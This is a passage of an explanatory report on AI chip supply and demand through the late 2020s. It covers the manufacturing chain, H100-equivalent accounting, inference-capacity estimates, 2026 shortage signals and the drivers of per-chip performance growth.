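# Can the supply of AI chips keep pace with demand in the late 2020s?

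## What goes into an AI chip, and how is computing power counted?

An AI chip is a packaged processor built for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. Companies connect thousands of these chips in data centres to make models (training) and to run the finished models for users (inference). The computing power used for both is called "compute". Demand for compute has grown several-fold a year, faster than the chip industry usually expands. Whether supply can keep pace through the late 2020s depends on fairly few components and companies.

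Manufacturers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell or could make, so outsiders estimate these figures from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, does much of this work. It focuses on three inputs to AI chips: logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor; and the advanced packaging that joins the two.

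### From blank wafer to data centre

Chipmaking starts with design, which takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge chip, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Designers use specifications from the factory to tailor the chip to one process node, or generation of manufacturing technology (such as 5 nm or 3 nm). A finished design therefore can't simply move to another company's factory when the first one is full.

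The factory begins with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, which works like a stencil. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and chemicals then etch away the material under the gaps. The factory repeats this cycle many times, first to form the transistors and then to lay down the metal wiring between them. The sequence takes hundreds of steps, and a defect at any of them can ruin a die. The share of dies that work is called the yield.

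The wafer usually goes to a different facility, which cuts it into rectangular dies and tests them. A memory company makes the HBM stacks in its own factories and ships them to the packager. Most leading AI chips are packaged using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin wiring layer called an interposer. On Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, six memory stacks surround one logic die, though Grunewald and Phenicie note that most versions ship with only five switched on. The packaged chip then goes through a final round of tests at extreme temperatures and voltages.

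Nvidia or a server company such as Dell mounts AI chips on boards with other processors for use in data centres, commonly with eight H100s to a server. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips mostly go into racks of 72, according to Epoch AI's notes on chip sales. The data centre's owner must also supply networking switches, storage, cooling, power equipment and the building. By Epoch AI's count, the largest site had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and about 300,000 by June 2025.

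Comparisons of factory capacity with chip sales need to account for the time between production and shipment. In estimates from March 2026, Epoch AI assumes that logic dies are made about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. Memory must be ready when packaging starts, so it is made at least 8 weeks before shipment. On these assumptions, chips shipped during 2025 used logic wafers made between roughly September 2024 and August 2025, while their memory and packaging came from roughly November 2024 to November 2025. A new wafer line that opened in mid-September would therefore add almost nothing to that year's shipments.

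Epoch AI treats these lags as approximate ranges. Its quarterly dataset on chip components uses a 12-week lag for logic, while the annual estimate uses 16 weeks. The difference hardly affects a yearly total but can shift supply from one quarter to the next.

### Who supplies what

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, makes the logic dies for nearly all leading AI chips and does the CoWoS packaging. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all the HBM. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a wafer.

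Most of the best-known AI chip companies design their own chips and pay TSMC to manufacture them. Nvidia designs GPUs (graphics processing units, named after the graphics chips they descend from). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's GPUs made up about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and more than 66% of the computing power. Google designs the TPU (tensor processing unit), mainly for its own data centres, and relies on the chip company Broadcom to do the physical design and place the orders with TSMC. Amazon designs the Trainium series for its own use, and AMD sells its Instinct series in competition with Nvidia. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it now builds its Ascend chips, which were roughly 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, through a separate Chinese supply chain.

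### Units of compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work, such as the total computation used to train a model, while FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures how fast a chip or data centre can work.

An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format now common in AI. Suppose a company runs 100,000 of them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and gets a third of the peak speed in practice. The chips would do 100,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million ÷ 3, or around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Half as many chips could do the same work in 180 days.

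The usual unit for adding up different makes of chip is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, defines it as the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, divided by the H100's figure and multiplied by the number of chips. "Dense" means that the count excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Ratios calculated from Epoch AI's sales table are about 0.3 for Nvidia's older A100, about 0.7 for Amazon's Trainium2 and only 0.15 for the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened heavily so that it could sell it in China.

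The number of chips can differ widely from the amount of computing power they provide. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Newer chips can each have more computing power than an H100. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Most estimates in Epoch AI's database could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

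The H100-equivalent is based on a chip's rated computing speed and doesn't account for memory. For example, Nvidia's H200, a 2024 update to the H100, still counts as exactly one H100, even though its main improvement was an increase in memory from 80 GB to 141 GB.

Memory matters because a processor can only work on numbers that have reached it. Engineers describe the limit with what they call a roofline model, one of the methods in Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*. In its simplest form:

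achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bytes read from memory per second × operations done per byte)

A hypothetical chip has a peak of 2,000 trillion operations a second and memory that delivers 4 trillion bytes a second. On a job that does 100 operations with each byte, it runs at 400 trillion operations a second, a fifth of its peak. Doubling the memory speed would double the work done on this job, while doubling the peak would not speed it up at all, even though the chip would then count as twice as many H100-equivalents.

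The unit also leaves out networking. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips that run it constantly exchange parts of the model and intermediate results, and a slow link leaves them waiting for data. To reduce these delays, Nvidia connects 72 GPUs within a rack through a single fast network. Networking accounts for about 15 to 20% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, and Epoch AI excludes most of that revenue when it estimates chip numbers.

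Growth in H100-equivalents can seriously understate growth in what the chips can do for users, because the unit leaves out memory and communication between chips. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) built an index for inference that includes both, as well as FLOP/s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) reports that, by this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year. Compute in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. The H100-equivalent is still the best unit available for adding up supply across makers and years, but it suits training better than inference.

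### Stock, flow and doubling times

The stock of compute is all the computing power in place at a given moment, and the flow is what the industry adds in a quarter or a year. Published growth rates sometimes refer to the stock and sometimes to the flow, and the two rates can differ for years at a time.

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the total available compute, a stock, had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. In October 2026 it estimated that the compute added each quarter, a flow, had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after roughly 6 times in 2023. The figures cover different periods, but they would differ even if the periods matched, because after a boom the stock grows faster than the flow for a while, then settles towards the same rate. For example, if the stock starts at zero and additions are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units in four successive years, the stock reaches 1,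 7, 22 and 59.5 units. The flow grows 2.5 times in both the third and fourth years, while the stock grows 3.1 times in the third and 2.7 times in the fourth.

Cumulative sales only approximate the installed stock. Epoch AI counts chips once they are delivered and ready to install, which can be some time before anyone switches them on, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. Leaving retired chips in the count matters little while sales are growing this fast. If sales grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, the last two years' chips make up 84% of everything ever sold (1 − 1/2.5²).

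Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. If a quantity grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *T* months it has grown by *g* to the power *T*/12. Setting that equal to 2 and solving gives the doubling time in months:

$T = 12 \ln 2 / \ln g$

| Growth per year (*g*) | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | about 9 months | 39 times |
| 3.3 times | about 7 months | 119 times |
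| 4 times | 6 months | 256 times |
| 5 times | about 5 months | 625 times |

Small differences in annual growth become large over four years, as the last column shows. If demand multiplied by 4 each year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, and supply by 2.5, a market that began in balance would end with demand more than six times supply. In reality, prices would rise and buyers would drop out long before then.

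### The scarcest input

A given chip needs its inputs in fixed amounts, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another. Output therefore follows a simple rule:

chips made = the smallest, across all inputs, of (supply of the input ÷ amount needed per chip)

The input with the smallest ratio is the bottleneck. In Epoch AI's words, production scales "only as fast as the slowest link".

In this invented example, each chip needs two logic dies, eight memory stacks and one slot on a packaging line. The table shows a month's supply of each and, in brackets, how many chips that would be enough for.

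| | Logic dies | Memory stacks | Packaging slots | Chips made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2,000 (1,000) | 7,200 (900) | 600 (600) | 600 |
| Packaging doubles | 2,000 (1,000) | 7,200 (900) | 1,200 (1,200) | 900 |
| Memory then grows by half | 2,000 (1,000) | 10,800 (1,350) | 1,200 (1,200) | 1,000 |

Packaging limits output at first. Doubling packaging capacity raises output by only 50%, because memory runs short at 900 chips. Increasing the memory supply by 50% then adds just 11%, because the logic dies run out. A projection based on packaging capacity alone would therefore be accurate only up to 900 chips.

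"Supply" here means the wafers, packaging and memory that AI chip makers can get, and they can sometimes get more by outbidding other customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 12% of the world's advanced logic production, but more than 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and more than 90% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value. They could in principle outbid phone makers for logic wafers. There were hardly any other buyers left to outbid for packaging and HBM, so more supply of those had to come from new production lines.

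The amount of memory needed per chip also changes, usually upwards. The memory that fills 141 H100s fills only 80 H200s. If memory is the bottleneck and Nvidia switches from the H100 to the newer H200, output falls by 43%, whether counted in chips or in H100-equivalents, even though the H200 is the better chip.

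## How fast are AI's computing needs growing?

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute went into training hundreds of models, though few of the newest ones. For inference, only rough proxies exist, such as the number of tokens that large companies process. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one.

### Training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. It estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against publication date for 428 models. The accompanying regression table gives 4.7, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2, so the estimate isn't precise to the decimal place. For frontier language models, the most capable of their time, Epoch AI estimates growth by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with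 an interval of 4 to 6.

GPT-3, which OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any training run that Epoch AI knows of. Training compute grew by an average of about 4.5 times a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and 3.9 times a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Both rates are a little below the fitted trend, but comparing only two models gives a crude estimate of growth.

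Larger runs than Grok 4's have probably taken place since. If compute keeps growing 5 times a year, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be around ten times that size. Outsiders can't check this, because they would need to know either the model's size and the amount of training data, or how many chips ran and for how long. The leading labs rarely publish these figures for their newest models. Epoch AI's table of estimates up to September 2025 has no closed GPT model from OpenAI after GPT-4.5 and no Claude model from Anthropic after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from February 2025. It has no Gemini model from Google after February 2024. Many of the later entries are open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download, and most of those used less than a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. A trend fitted only to the latest entries would therefore probably understate how fast the largest runs are growing.

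A lab's final training runs also use only a small part of its compute. In the previous section's example, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days did about as much computation as training Grok 4 required. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which together could have done that computation in about five days on the same assumptions.

Much of the rest goes to research. Labs try new methods on smaller models, test variants and abandon runs that don't work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes most of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 to research and experiments, and notes the same pattern at other labs. Inference takes the remainder. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute at $4.1 billion for R&D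 and $2.7 billion for inference.

Inference is also becoming part of research, because labs now use their own models to write code and run experiments. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't continue for long.

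### The labs' total use

Total compute is a better measure of a lab's needs than its largest training run. OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. That is enough to power about 1.5 million average American homes.

Epoch AI converts these figures to H100-equivalents using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year. OpenAI mostly rents chips on long contracts, so the chips it adds each year should resemble the mix Nvidia sold that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

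| End of year | Power capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | about 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | about 390,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | about 1.7 million |

Power capacity roughly tripled each year, while computing power roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's true total for 2025 could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.2 million chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a rough cross-check based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which implies a similar number of chips at plausible rental prices. Neither method counts the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add about 25%.

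Anthropic does not publish regular figures for its computing capacity. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but that is a competitor's estimate. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

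Spending growth is only a rough guide to compute growth. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so quadrupling spending in a year should buy about five times as much compute. But rental prices for existing chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which would cancel the gain in cost-effectiveness for a lab renting at current prices.

The labs expected to keep growing fast. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 was "low double-digit" gigawatts. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). That is more than three times the capacity Anthropic was thought to have at the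 end of 2025. The labs can grow faster than the chip industry for a while because they started with a small share of the world's compute.

### How many tokens can the world's chips produce?

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, May 2026) is the most detailed public comparison of supply and demand for inference. It starts with one model, Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. For supply, the paper counts all the Nvidia GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million GPUs in racks of 72. These made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

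In the basic case, a user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000 tokens. The model reads the prompt, then writes the answer. As in the roofline model, each stage takes as long as the slower of doing the arithmetic and moving data between memory and processor.

The model can process all the tokens in a prompt at once. Each of its 32 billion active parameters needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so an 8,000-token prompt takes 2 × 32 billion × 8,000, or about 5 × 10¹⁴, operations. A GB200 rack can do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second with 4-bit numbers, so this takes about 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step that relates the prompt's tokens to one another, brings the total to about 1 millisecond. The rack must also fetch the model's 500 gigabytes of weights from memory. This takes 0.9 milliseconds at 576 terabytes a second, but the rack only has to do it once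 for all the prompts it processes together. With 100 prompts, the arithmetic takes 100 milliseconds and moving the data takes about 1, so arithmetic limits how fast the model can process prompts.

Writing works differently because each new token depends on the one before. The rack has to fetch the weights again for every token, or 1,000 times for a full answer, which takes 868 milliseconds. It also has to fetch each user's KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the model from rereading the whole conversation at every step. All users share the cost of fetching the weights, but each has a separate cache. For *B* users served together, the times in milliseconds are:

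| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 1 × *B* | 0.9 + 0.0005 × *B* |
| Writing answers | 0.5 × *B* | 868 + 0.5 × *B* |

With 100 users, writing answers takes 50 milliseconds of arithmetic and 918 milliseconds of moving data, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Operators can use the arithmetic units to read the next group's prompts while they would otherwise be idle. For *B* users, the full cycle then takes as long as the slower of the two tasks, which is 1.5 × *B* milliseconds for arithmetic and about 869 + 0.5 × *B* for moving data. At 100 users, a rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second. Output rises with each added user until the two times are equal, at about 869 users and 670,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point, adding users slows everyone's answers without increasing output.

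Epoch AI accounts for speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. This raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times when memory is the limit, but doesn't help once arithmetic is.

Real systems fall short of these figures. To correct for this, Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The model fit the tests best when it assumed that racks reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. In the basic case, these corrections reduce the output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

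Epoch AI repeated the calculation for prompts of 25,000 and 128,000 tokens, which are closer to the lengths coding agents work with. The last column below adds the prompt tokens for each answer.

| Prompt and answer (tokens) | Output tokens per second, all racks | Including prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | about 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | about 160 billion |
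| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | about 65 billion |

The estimate of 0.5 to 20 billion output tokens a second covers a 40-fold range. Much of that range exists because an agent reads far more text for each token it writes. If prompts are counted too, the range is less than threefold.

For a fixed model and prompt length, Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, in line with growth in the world's computing power. Memory bandwidth is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year. The 4.6-fold growth in Li's index suggests that an estimate of 3.4-fold may be too low for long agent tasks.

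### Is demand growing faster?

Epoch AI's main evidence on demand is the number of tokens processed. Google reported processing 1.2 billion a second across its products, and the research group Exponential View estimated about 5 billion a second for all providers. Both totals had been growing about tenfold a year. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity grows 2.9-fold each year.

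Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day if prompts were 25 times as long as answers. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend $300 a day, enough to buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has around 30 million software engineers, and about 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of the world's engineers used AI every day, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second at Meta's rate, or 4 billion at Apple's. With the longest prompts, the higher figure is eight times what the chips could produce.

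The 10-fold growth in tokens is weaker evidence than it appears in the scenario for engineers. Google's count very likely includes prompts as well as answers, and if so, Exponential View's should too. Its 5 billion tokens a second should then be compared with a capacity of 65 to 180 billion, so the chips could have handled 13 to 36 times the measured traffic. At the growth rates above, demand would use up that margin in two and a half to three and a half years.

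The 13-fold margin could also be much smaller, because some models' tokens cost more to produce than others'. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 was priced at $30 per million output tokens, compared with $4 for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of GPT-5.5's price is gross profit and that Kimi sells at close to cost, which would make a GPT-5.5 token nearly four times as expensive to produce. If every token came from a model like GPT-5.5 and half the chips were used for research, the margin would shrink to less than twofold. Including the world's other AI chips would raise it somewhat.

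Token counts can also grow without more chips if models become cheaper to run. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the 9-fold rate, cheaper models doing the same kinds of work could account for nearly all of the 10-fold growth in tokens. In practice, users tend to spend the savings on better models and longer tasks. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, describes agents that take 20 to 100 turns over a single task. Later turns can reuse much of the work from earlier ones, which Epoch AI's single-turn calculation leaves out. But SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, points out that long conversations fill up the high-bandwidth memory, so operators have to move part of the cached work to slower storage.

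Revenue partly corrects for these differences, because customers pay more for tokens that cost more to produce. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue is growing about as fast as inference capacity, and Anthropic's is growing much faster. Demand for compute is therefore probably growing faster than supply, but by less than the token counts suggest.

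All of these figures also depend on price. Epoch AI asked how many tokens people would want at current prices, but prices rise in a shortage. Some customers pay more, others switch to smaller models, and providers limit how much the rest can use. A shortage should therefore lead to usage limits and higher rental prices for computing power.

### Signs of shortage in 2026

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times. It also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. Prices per GPU-hour had risen by about 30% by May. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand, despite record capital spending.

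In August, OpenAI restored a five-hour usage cap for some ChatGPT subscribers that it had dropped earlier in the summer, according to *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog critical of the industry. Usage caps are fairly weak evidence, since a company might also set them to limit its losses on heavy users who pay a flat fee. Rents for AI chips are better evidence because many buyers and sellers set them.

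The news on rents became mixed in November. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, in The Information, described a "sudden overhang of supply". *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, a later article there, cited brokers who thought some start-ups had rented too much. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a commentary from 30 November, added that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had cut its rents for Blackwell chips by more than a quarter. New US restrictions on remote access to advanced chips by Chinese users had also freed up some capacity.

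Market-wide prices were still higher than in the summer. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story from early December, gives two price indexes for Nvidia's B200. The data company Ornn's index rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months, and SemiAnalysis's rose from $5.52 to $6.62. The gap between them shows how rough such indexes are, but both increases are large. Ornn saw on-demand prices drop slightly when the restrictions began, but described this as a one-off. The head of one cloud company estimated that perhaps 1 gigawatt, about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, would come back onto the market, and didn't expect that to cause a glut.

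*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that token prices fell during 2026 while GPU rents rose. Epoch AI had predicted that a compute shortage would make tokens from large models more expensive. The average price across all models could still fall if customers moved to cheaper models, or if better software produced more tokens per GPU-hour. Weaker demand is another possible explanation. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese market digest from 4 December, mentions that some trackers show slowing growth in token use. But if demand were falling outright, rents should have fallen too. In early December compute still looked scarce, though some buyers had more than they needed.

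## How fast is the supply of computing power growing, and why?

Since 2024, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the slower rate continues, the chips sold each year will have about one and a half times the computing power of all the chips sold in earlier years combined.

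The supply of computing power is growing because chipmakers are selling more chips and each chip can do more computation. These two trends face different limits, so forecasters need to consider them separately when projecting supply to 2030.

### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *Methodology* bases its Nvidia estimates on the company's quarterly revenue from data centre computing. Epoch AI removes 1 to 5% for software and cloud services and splits the rest among chip models using executives' remarks to investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips, and converts that number to H100-equivalents.

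For example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell chips in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $33,000 to $42,000 each, that means 260,000 to 330,000 chips. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the total is roughly 650,000 to 830,000 H100-equivalents.

If the assumed price is 10% too high, the estimated chip count is about 10% too low. But a percentage error that stays the same from year to year doesn't affect the growth rate, so estimates of growth are more reliable than estimates of totals.

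Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a partial check on Epoch AI's model. Huang said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. In H100-equivalents, its total is about 7% below Huang's. It undercounts the newer Blackwell chips and slightly overcounts the older Hopper chips, so it may understate recent growth a little.

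The evidence for other companies is weaker. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs by dividing its estimate of what Google pays Broadcom by a price per chip, which it calculates from the cost of parts and Broadcom's profit margin. The Huawei figures come from outside analysts. Epoch AI has the least confidence in its estimates for Amazon, which rely mainly on one disclosure about Trainium2 volumes.

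### Has growth slowed?

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the stock of compute had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. This was a single trend for the whole period, so it included the 2023 surge. If sales grow 6 times in one year and 2.5 times in each of the next two, their average growth is about 3.3 times a year (the cube root of 6 × 2.5 × 2.5). The close match is partly luck, because sales and stock grow at different rates. But the surge is large enough to explain the drop from 3.3 to 2.5, so the drop isn't evidence that supply slowed during 2026.

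Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025. (Its January total of "more than 15 million" used Nvidia results only up to October.) This was also about 20 million chips, so the average chip was roughly as fast as an H100. Sales in the last quarter were about 4 million H100-equivalents, so if installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running at the end of the year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of these.

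Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention some evidence of this in *The Epoch Brief*, but it isn't statistically significant. There are only about ten quarters of data, and many of the underlying estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5, so only a large change would stand out.

A lull between chip generations could also look like a slowdown. Nvidia had only recently started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, and Epoch AI notes that the company had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. If growth stays low once Rubin is selling in volume, the case for a real slowdown will be much stronger.

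### More chips or better chips?

Growth in compute equals growth in the number of chips multiplied by growth in compute per chip. The Nvidia rows below add up Epoch AI's estimates for individual chip models. The third row compares monthly averages and leaves out chips made for China.

| Sales | Number of chips | Compute per chip | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | 2.7 times | 2.2 times | 5.8 times |
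| Nvidia, Q3 2023 to Q3 2024 | 2.7 times | 0.9 times | 2.4 times |
| Nvidia outside China, 2024 to January–October 2025 | 1.3 times | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
| Google TPUs, fiscal Q2 to Q3 2026 | 1.65 times | 1.21 times | 2 times |

During 2023, Nvidia's customers moved from the A100 to the H100, which is about three times as fast. A year later that switch was over, and the average chip had become slightly less powerful. The US had banned sales to China of the H800, a variant of the H100, and Nvidia was selling the much weaker H20 there instead. By the third quarter of 2024, the H20 made up about a quarter of Nvidia's AI chips but only 5% of their computing power. The number of chips grew equally fast in both periods, so for Nvidia the slowdown in computing power growth after 2023 came entirely from chip quality.

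The pattern reversed in 2025, when Blackwell replaced Hopper and Nvidia's compute grew 2.5 times with only about 30% more chips. Chip quality improves in steps, when a new generation arrives, so growth over one or two quarters can be a poor guide to the trend.

Google's TPUs improved less in 2026. In the fiscal quarter that ended on 2 August, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs than in the quarter before, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled. The average TPU therefore became about 21% more powerful, rising from around 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents. A TPUv7 is equivalent to only 2.3 H100s, so the shipments probably included newer chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of Google's TPU 8i that quarter. Most of the doubling still came from shipping more chips. That pace can't continue for long, since doubling every quarter would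 mean 16-fold growth in a year.

Over longer periods, the number of chips and the performance of each chip seem to contribute about equally to growth. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015. If that continued, total computing power would need 1.56 times as many chips each year to grow 2.5 times a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, expected production to grow 1.65 times a year and chip efficiency 1.35 times. It measured efficiency as performance per area of silicon, so a chip with two dies counts as more production, whereas Epoch AI counts it as one better chip.

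Supply is running slightly ahead of the AI 2027 forecast, which projected that the world's compute would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Chips sold by the end of 2025 totaled 20 million H100-equivalents, and if that total grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will reach 125 million by the end of 2027.

### Where better chips come from

The 8-bit computing speed of a single Nvidia chip rose about eightfold between the A100 of 2020 and the Blackwell chips of 2024. Several kinds of improvement contributed, and some of them cannot be repeated before 2030.

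Denser transistors are the traditional source of growth in computing power. Process names such as "5 nm" no longer correspond to any length on the chip, so TSMC's comparisons between its own processes are more useful. TSMC says that its main 3 nm process fits about 1.6 times as many logic transistors into a given area as 5 nm, but only about 1.3 times as many transistors for a chip that mixes logic with memory and other circuits. The 2 nm process, which went into mass production in late 2025, is at least 1.15 times as dense as 3 nm for a mixed chip. Together, the two steps increased density about 1.5 times in five and a half years, or roughly 8% a year.

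Mixed chips gain less mainly because on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking. This memory, called SRAM, stores numbers next to the arithmetic units. Each bit normally sits in a cell of six transistors, and small differences between the transistors can make the cell lose its value, so cells are hard to shrink further. A cell has the same area in TSMC's main 3 nm process as at 5 nm. At 2 nm, the memory is about a tenth denser.

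Suppose logic fills 60% of a 5 nm die and memory fills 40%. At 3 nm, logic is 1.6 times as dense, so it needs only 37.5% of the original die area, while memory still needs 40%. The new die is 77.5% as large as the old one, so its overall density is only 1.29 times as high. Memory now fills more than half of the die, so the next improvement in logic density will help even less.

AI chips can still make some of these gains because they adopt new processes late. The H100 and Blackwell both use versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, and Rubin moves to 3 nm. There is time for perhaps one or two more steps by 2030, but none is likely to match the average gain of 1.6 times a year that chips have made so far.

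Smaller transistors also used to save power automatically. The power a circuit uses in switching is proportional to

$P = C V^2 f$

where *C* is capacitance, *V* is voltage and *f* is how often the circuit switches. Until about 2005, making transistors smaller by a factor *k* reduced both *C* and *V* by *k* and let *f* rise by *k*. Power per transistor therefore fell by *k*², while the number of transistors in a given area rose by *k*². Engineers could add more transistors and run them faster without making the chip hotter, a pattern known as Dennard scaling.

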